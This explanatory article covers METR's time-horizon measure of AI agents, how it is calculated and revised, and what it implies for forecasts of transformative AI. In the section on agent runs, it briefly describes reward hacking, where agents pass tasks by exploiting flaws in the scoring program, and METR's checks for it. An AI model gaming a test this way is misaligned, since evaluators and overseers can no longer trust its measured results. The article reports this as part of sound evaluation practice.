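# AI agents' task performance as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive

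## Why would an agent's performance say anything about when transformative AI arrives?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would bring about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Karnofsky (2016) gave this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser later wrote, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The definition is unusual because it specifies an effect on the world rather than a particular ability. Researchers cannot test a model for that effect directly, so they test whether it can complete a piece of work and use the results to argue about when transformative AI will arrive.

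Most of that testing now involves agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools and runs its loop of actions. Researchers score agents on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite, and compare them with a human baseline, which is the measured or estimated time a skilled person needs for each task. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to complete tasks that researchers predict the agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

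The best-known suite belongs to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The suite held 170 tasks when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon as a measure. One of the easiest tasks is to pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the hardest is to rewrite a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster, which takes a person eight hours. A two-hour time horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the agent works, though the name misleads some people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

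### From exam questions to agent tasks

Earlier benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) were mostly sets of short questions with known answers, and they were poorly suited to forecasting. Kwa and colleagues list three faults. Many of the questions were artificial and had no economic value. Test makers often kept only the questions that the best models of the day got wrong, which makes any comparison with people unfair to the models. The worst fault for forecasting was that the tests saturated: within a few years the best models failed too few questions for the test to measure them. Forecasters were left with short trends on different scales and no way to join them. Human completion time offers a common scale for comparing a three-second task with an eight-hour one, or a model from 2019 with one from 2025.

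The questions also had little to do with jobs. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million for tests of agents on consequential real-world tasks. It said that almost no existing benchmark tried to measure the difficult, open-ended work that makes up most professional work.

Forecasters have also used other methods, none of them very satisfactory. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reviews several. Experts can give very different answers to similar survey questions. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and arrived at a median of 2050 for transformative AI. The AI Futures Project now considers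 trends in agent performance better evidence than comparisons with the brain, but concedes that such trends sometimes break and that benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world ability.

### The chain from a score to a transformation

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of eight hours. To get from that number to transformative AI, a forecaster has to accept five statements in turn:

1. The agent finished about half of the eight-hour tasks in the suite.
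2. It would finish about half of other tasks of the same kind and length.
3. It can do work of similar difficulty inside a real organisation.
4. Employers can hand whole jobs to such agents, or AI companies can hand them AI research.
5. The economy and society change as much as they did in the industrial revolution.

Forecasters get a date by measuring how fast the time horizon is growing and extrapolating the trend, as timeline models such as the AI Futures Model do. But the trend is evidence only for the first statement. Each later statement needs its own evidence and can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

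Even on tasks similar to those in the suite, an agent's success can be hard to predict. A 50% success rate need not mean that the agent has an even chance on each task. In an example from METR, an agent running GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So the forecast for a new task depends heavily on which third it resembles. The suite also has to include tasks that the agent sometimes fails, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

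METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The human baseline comes from people with about as little context as a new hire, and an employee who knows the project gets far more done in eight hours. The test tasks cover mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that a program can't score.

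Some researchers doubt that any test of this kind can be used to forecast job automation. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls building complex benchmarks for this purpose "fundamentally flawed". Its example is GDPval, OpenAI's costly and carefully built set of realistic tasks from across the US economy. The objection is strong because GDPval fixes several of the faults that METR admits in its own suite, and should have come close to working if realism alone were enough.

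The last step, from automation to transformation, is hard even to state precisely. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used specific events to stand in for "broad transformative changes to society", one of which was an unprecedented fall in global energy consumption. The organisers also asked about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, defined through effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Even with these definitions, some participants seemed to have understood the questions differently.

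### Two routes, and the milestones along them

Much of the disagreement about timelines comes from the "or" in the fourth statement of the chain, which allows two routes to transformative AI. On the labour route, agents take over one occupation after another until the economy is transformed. On the research route, agents first take over the work of building AI, which speeds up progress, and the economy is then transformed by a later, much more capable system than the one researchers tested.

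METR's task suite bears much more directly on the research route than on the labour route. Software engineering and machine learning are a small part of the labour market but make up much of the work at an AI company. A forecaster who expects the labour route has to extrapolate from the results to nursing, sales and law. One who expects the research route has a smaller extrapolation to make at first, from programming tests to real programming and research, but must then argue that automated AI research would lead to AI that is good at everything else.

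The AI Futures Project has defined three milestones that forecasters now use to mark progress along the research route. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes one of them, the Automated Coder, as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Under the stricter definition in the group's model, an AI placed in the present day would have to be as productive on its own as the company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

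Coding is only part of research. Research also requires choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher has both coding ability and research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

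Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work, not just the kinds done at an AI company. In the model, such an AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. TED-AI doesn't automatically count as transformative AI, because it is defined by its ability, and somebody would still have to put that ability to use. But it is hard to imagine an economy that had TED-AI and didn't change much.

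Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to any of these. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that it would take about two years to get from an agent that succeeds at 80% of month-long benchmark tasks to AI that can do all the engineering in AI research. It guesses that AI could do all of the research between three months and a year and a half after that.

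### How far a result should move a forecast

With a chain this long, it is easy to be impressed by a new result and hard to decide what it is worth. The rule comes from probability theory. A result is evidence for short timelines only as far as it is likelier to occur if timelines are short than if they are long. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it converts the old odds into the new ones:

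new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Take a forecaster who gives a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2035 (the numbers here are all invented). The odds are 3 to 7. Then an agent completes a month-long software project. The forecaster thinks there was a 40% chance of seeing this by now if transformative AI is coming before 2035, and a 10% chance if it is coming later. The likelihood ratio is 4, the new odds are 12 to 7, and the forecast rises from 30% to 63%. Here is the same forecaster, again starting from 30%, faced with other news:

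| Result | Chance of it if before 2035 | Chance of it if later | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent completes a month-long project | 40% | 10% | 4 | 63% |
| Time horizon keeps to its old trend | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Time horizon falls behind its old trend | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 18% |
| A strange result, equally unlikely either way | 5% | 5% | 1 | 30% |

The second row is the common case, in which a new model sets a record that falls on the trend line. The forecaster already expected this, so the 30% forecast rises by only three points. Had the trend failed, the forecast would have dropped by twelve. Steady progress should therefore raise a forecast a little at a time, and a stall should lower it by more. The last row shows that a surprising result isn't necessarily evidence. Even a result that astonishes everyone should leave the forecast unchanged if it was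 equally improbable on either view.

Fast progress can therefore lengthen someone's timelines. In a piece Redwood Research published in August 2025, the author lowered their estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. METR's time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, but the author had thought an even larger jump was quite plausible, and it hadn't happened.

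A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice by accident. If two month-long projects were independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 4, the forecast in the example would rise to 87%. But two scores from the same suite are seldom independent. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors in their horizon estimates are highly correlated between models, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the estimates for every model tested on it.

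Lifland and colleagues applied the rule in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4%. So they threw out the simulated futures that did not match this speed-up. In those that remained, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

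Tadepalli (2026) replied in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were updating too quickly, and that part of the acceleration probably came from extra computing power for experiments. If so, METR's finding was also fairly likely in a world where AI helps researchers only modestly, which makes the likelihood ratio smaller. The other objection is that METR's report was about AI automating AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt a later step in the chain, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. They expect that step to be slowed by things like collecting data in fields outside AI research. The report had no bearing on that step, so its likelihood ratio there is 1. Someone who gives that step a 40% chance of happening quickly could become certain that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 and still have no reason to go above 40% for TED-AI soon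 after.

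## How is a time horizon calculated, and how exact is it?

METR calculates a time horizon from how long people take to complete each task and how often an agent completes it. The agent's results are fairly easy to collect, because METR can run the same agent on a task as often as it likes. Human times are slow and expensive to collect, and METR doesn't have them for every task.

### The tasks

The original 170 tasks came from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 of them, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does it. RE-Bench supplied seven hard problems in machine learning engineering, each of which METR rates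 at eight hours. The other 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single-step questions that take between one and 30 seconds, like the one about the shell script. METR wrote them to measure models from before 2023, which were too weak for the longer tasks.

A program can score every task, and a person can do each one from the written instructions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of METR's paper, reports that someone completed each task at least once, though often that person was on METR's staff.

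Some tasks are variants of each other, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 crossword. METR groups these into families and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of four crossword tasks therefore counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

### The human times

METR measures how long the tasks take people by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The original paper used more than 800 of these attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours.

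When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people who took one hour and four hours, that is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result, but it isn't the only reasonable choice. In a note on common misreadings of its work, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

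METR's treatment of failures matters more. People failed 272 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR left all of these out when it calculated the task times. The note's author, a main author of the paper, explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. That justifies leaving out some failures, but probably not all. Suppose one person finishes a task in three hours and another gives up after ten. METR would record three hours, although the second attempt suggests that most people would need longer.

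For 21 of the original tasks METR had no human times at all, so its researchers estimated them.

The times also depend heavily on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real changes to METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict, so a time horizon is measured in contractor hours.

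### The agent's runs

METR first tests a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts each task in the main suite six times, down from about eight in the original paper, within limits on time and on how much text it can process.

Each run must count as either a pass or a fail. When a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. For HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the target score that human testers also had to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for about eight hours.

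An agent can also get a passing score without doing the work by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

### The curve

METR now has a length and a success rate for each task, and fits a curve to them:

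p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the agent has a 50% chance of success.

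The formula is easier to use by hand when it gives the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = (h / t)^β

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Exam designers use a similar curve in item response theory, but they estimate each question's difficulty from test-takers' answers. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it can express an agent's ability in hours, and any errors in the human times affect the result.

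This invented example is small enough to fit by hand. An agent attempts 25 unrelated tasks, five at each of five lengths, with six runs per task, for a total of 30 runs at each length.

| Task length | Successes in 30 runs | Odds if h = 1 hour and β = 1 | Predicted successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 23 | 4 | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 hours | 8 | 1/2 | 10 |
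| 4 hours | 7 | 1/4 | 6 |

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the h and β that make the observed results most probable. The horizon, h, is easy to find here. It is one hour, because the results are symmetrical around that length. The agent failed four-hour tasks as often as it completed 15-minute tasks, and failed two-hour tasks as often as it completed 30-minute tasks.

Finding the slope takes some trial and error. A slope of 0.5 predicts 20 successes at 15 minutes and 10 at four hours, which is too flat. A slope of 2 predicts 28 and 2, which is too steep. A slope of 1 looks about right. The exact test is to multiply the number of doublings each length is from one hour (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2) by the successes in that row, then add up the five results. At the best slope, the observed and predicted successes give the same total. Both totals are −46 at a slope of 1, so that is the best slope.

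The agent's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 60 × 1/4 = 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is a point on the curve, so the observed pass rate can differ from 80%, and the agent passed 77% of its runs on 15-minute tasks. The 80% horizon also depends strongly on the curve's slope. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 0.5, it would be less than four minutes.

To estimate how much chance could have affected the result, METR repeats the calculation thousands of times on random samples of its data. It draws task families, then tasks within them, then runs of those tasks, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note says its author has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. So it makes little sense to care whether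 a new model has beaten the record by 10%.

### What a horizon doesn't measure

A horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs or what share of a job it can do. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. METR points out that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix. To estimate from a horizon how much an agent speeds up work, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves.

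A task's length also has to come from a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's idea of a long task is more like fixing a complex system where each repair exposes another fault.

Time horizons are harder to interpret for very long tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that many of these are really single tasks, and suggests in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that most software projects that take many months of work may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if it works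 even partly, agents with an 80-hour horizon could build things that take much more than 80 hours of work.

### New tasks and a corrected mistake

METR revised its measurements twice in early 2026. In January it released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. METR also switched to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source program for running evaluations, which made little difference to the results.

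The new tasks changed the estimates more. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates were within the old ranges, but the one for GPT-4 was slightly below its range. Growth also looked faster, because estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones.

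METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, and the uncertainty ranges for the best models became narrower. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and the times for the rest were estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks with estimated times far longer than any in the original suite.

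The second revision, on 3 March 2026, corrected a mistake in the fit. METR's code used regularisation, a penalty meant to prevent extreme estimates, which made every curve slightly too flat. This mattered most for the strongest agents, because they failed too few long tasks to show clearly where their curves crossed 50%, and the flatter slope moved that crossing to longer tasks. Removing the penalty reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

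### Testing the other assumptions

Finding one mistake raised the worry that there were others. On 20 March 2026, METR published a note testing how much its results depended on other choices. The tests mostly used Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at that point.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks can distort the estimate. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so the failures make the fitted curve flatter. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. This is a fault in the method, because an agent that does better on easy tasks and no worse on hard ones should not get a shorter 50% horizon.

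METR also recalculated the horizons without the tasks that are publicly available online, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor on the public RE-Bench tasks, including one that it passed every time and the older model never passed. This raises the suspicion that it was trained on those tasks, but Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and the model also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a handful of tasks can change a result.

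The note's author was least sure about errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates come within a factor of four. Some of the recorded times are plainly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task its author wrote in an easy and a hard version. METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one.

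Such errors don't simply average out at the top of the scale. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be the ones that METR overestimated, just as the highest marks in an exam tend to include some good luck. Agents that pass these tasks get credit for more hours than they should. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, watched how the horizons moved, and extrapolated backwards to a state with no error. For Opus 4.6 the results were:

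| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| All tasks, corrected for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The last figure is less than half the standard one and barely inside the 95% range, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. The correction is very rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Even so, most reasonable changes METR tried shortened the 50% horizons of recent models. Anyone who needs a single number should probably use one somewhat below the published figure.

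METR also found that giving every agent the same slope better predicted results on unseen tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They also dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, they found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but part of that growth was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

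Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that the published 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten, a much larger error than METR found.

### Putting the failed attempts back

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the people who had failed, which METR's note had not done. METR also treats each human time as exact, although it may come from only a few people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty when calculating the horizons and doubling times.

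Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase makes sense, but if METR is right that many people failed for irrelevant reasons, the true correction should be smaller.

This works in the opposite direction from METR's correction for random errors, which lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%. If the two effects multiplied, a horizon of 10 hours would become between 9 and 10.3 hours. Their nearly cancelling out would be a coincidence, so it isn't a reason to trust the published figure to within 10%.

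Uncertainty in the human times made the range around each horizon 14% wider, which is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. An error that affects all the times in the same direction would be more serious. If METR's testers were all too fast or too slow by the typical difference in speed between two people, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every human time is 40% too short, so is every horizon. A rise from one hour to two then becomes a rise from 1.67 hours to 3.33, which is still one doubling in the same number of months.

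The doubling time is wrong only if the errors differ between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and mean that horizons have grown faster than the published figures show. The public data can't rule this out. The January note mentions a similar worry from Tom Cunningham, also at METR, that because most of the long tasks have only estimated times, a consistent error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

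An error in one model's measured horizon distorts a short trend more than a long one. The rise from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is about 14.4 doublings. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is six hours, there were 13.4, and the average doubling took 7% longer than it seemed. The rise from about two hours for OpenAI's o3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is only 2.6 doublings. The same error would reduce that to 1.6, and the average doubling would have taken about 60% longer than it seemed.

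## How fast are time horizons growing?

METR's headline doubling time fell from about seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. Part of the fall is real, because AI progress sped up in about 2024. The rest comes from changes to the tasks and from fitting the trend to more recent models.

To find the doubling time, METR plots the 50% horizon of each leading model against its release date, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth:

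h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time. In three years, a horizon grows about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months and about a thousandfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

### The trend up to January 2026

The original paper found a smooth trend for models released between 2019 and early 2025. When METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it fitted the trend again on the old and new tasks, starting from three different years. These are the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR gave them:

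| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| From 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

On both sets of tasks, time horizons grow faster when growth is measured from a later year. So the new tasks made the speed-up look bigger, but they didn't create it.

The first row doesn't show this. METR reused its old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the long trend instead of retesting those models, partly because they would have needed a very different scaffold. The new estimates were lower for GPT-4 and higher for the newest models, which bent the trend line in the middle but left its average slope almost the same.

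The change from 165 to 131 days may not be just noise, even though it is within the old interval. METR points out that the interval shows how much the estimate could vary with a completely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall, but this judgement about the tasks doesn't prove that 131 days is closer to the truth.

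Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 are fragile because they depend on few models. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in a personal LessWrong post that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated 109 days for models since 2024 on the original tasks, shorter than either of Greenblatt's figures. The most likely reason is a handful of models released in autumn 2025, especially Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon on those tasks was twice GPT-5's.

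### The suite runs out of hard tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. That was twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. At the start of the year, Cotra had calculated that the long-run trend would bring the best horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December.

But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the pace since 2023, time horizons would take nearly 16 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

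Saturation affects a time horizon differently from an ordinary test score. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares time horizons with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Around 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and since 2024 the best models have all scored between 88% and 93%. A time horizon has no maximum. METR finds it by looking for the task length at which an agent starts to fail, and the longest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours. If an agent passes many of those, its results fit a horizon of 15 hours almost as well as one of 60.

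METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (METR made the 14.5-hour estimate before it corrected the mistake in its fit.) Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Time Horizon 1.1 was only a few weeks old when METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the suite as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and put the warning about measurements above 16 hours on the page. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart ended there. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no horizon.

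### Longer tasks

The obvious remedy was to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically times about four people per task, so each task would cost about $32,000, and 30 of them almost $1 million. Some attempts would also fail, leaving METR with no usable completion time. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

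Estimating task lengths allowed METR to use much longer tasks, called TH2, in its update of 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks are also more open-ended, and that the models still did worse than people on those that call for judgement.

Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons double every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. A naive extrapolation puts the horizon at 200 hours, or five working weeks, in July 2027. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can already do tasks that take people about one working week.

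Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a little over eight months from November 2026, which agrees with the July date. The same calculation gives April and November 2027 for the two ends of the interval, and March 2028 for the old doubling time of seven months.

Three models provide a rough check on the 3.6-month doubling time. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours by November 2026. The horizon therefore doubled about three times in each year, or once every four months.

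The check has the same weakness as METR's own estimate, because it depends on the lengths of the longest tasks. If those tasks would take people half as long as METR thinks, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is closer to 20 hours. That would mean two doublings in the last year instead of three, or one every six months, which is not much faster than the old trend. An error of that size is quite possible, because METR's estimates for single tasks are often wrong by more than a factor of two, as the previous section explained. But errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the trend would slow this much only if the estimates were too high on average.

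### Did AI really speed up in 2024?

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in the difficulty of tasks is a reason to doubt the speed-up in 2024. Because of it, a model needs only a small improvement to go from a two-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had one of about five, and o1 was at 40 minutes by that December. The leading models therefore crossed most of this range in 2024, just when the trend seemed to speed up.

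This can't be the whole explanation, because the fast pace continued after o1 had left the range. Outside that range, a doubling means about as much at one hour as at ten. But Nguyen and Fithian had no tasks as long as the new ones in TH2, and nobody has shown that the relationship holds for tasks that long.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is better evidence because it doesn't use human times, so errors in METR's measurements of them can't affect it. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimates both the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty from the scores alone. The result is harder to interpret than a number of hours. The ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

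The two measures aren't completely independent. Companies train their models to do well on problems whose answers a program can check, and such problems are common in all kinds of AI benchmarks. The agreement between the measures is good evidence that AI improved faster at checkable problems after 2024, but much weaker evidence about work that nobody can check quickly.

### Why the pace changed

The most popular explanation for the speed-up is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, as in coding and mathematics, and METR's suite consists mainly of such tasks. AI companies began using it much more at about the time the trend sped up.

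If reinforcement learning is the cause, the fast pace may not last. When reinforcement learning used a tiny share of the computing power for training, a company could increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. Once it makes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as total computing power. Before 2024, total computing power grew three- to fourfold a year, roughly as fast as time horizons. Some forecasters therefore expected doubling times to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

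Forecasters can also expect too much from reinforcement learning. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that much larger training runs would produce a large jump in 2025, to an eight-hour horizon by August. Companies did greatly increase training, but GPT-5, the best model at that point, had a horizon of just over two hours.

Higher spending on each run is another possible cause. Reasoning models (o1 was OpenAI's first) use more computing power per task because they work through a problem at length before answering. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, has argued that this extra computation was the main source of recent gains. Spending per run can't increase tenfold every year for long either, so this explanation also predicts a slowdown. But the limit may be further off than it seems, because companies can afford to spend more on each task as agents take on longer ones. A person paid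 $50 an hour costs $2,000 for a 40-hour task, so an agent that does it for $200 still costs far less.

AI's own contribution to AI research can't explain much of the speed-up in 2024, since METR's experiment with experienced open-source developers found that even the models of early 2025 slowed them down. AI's contribution is a serious candidate for explaining the later doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic. That doubling is relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, so it comes on top of the 2024 speed-up. METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

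Lifland and colleagues based their 1.7-fold speed-up on METR's guess that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the finding with Anthropic's safety policy, which defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

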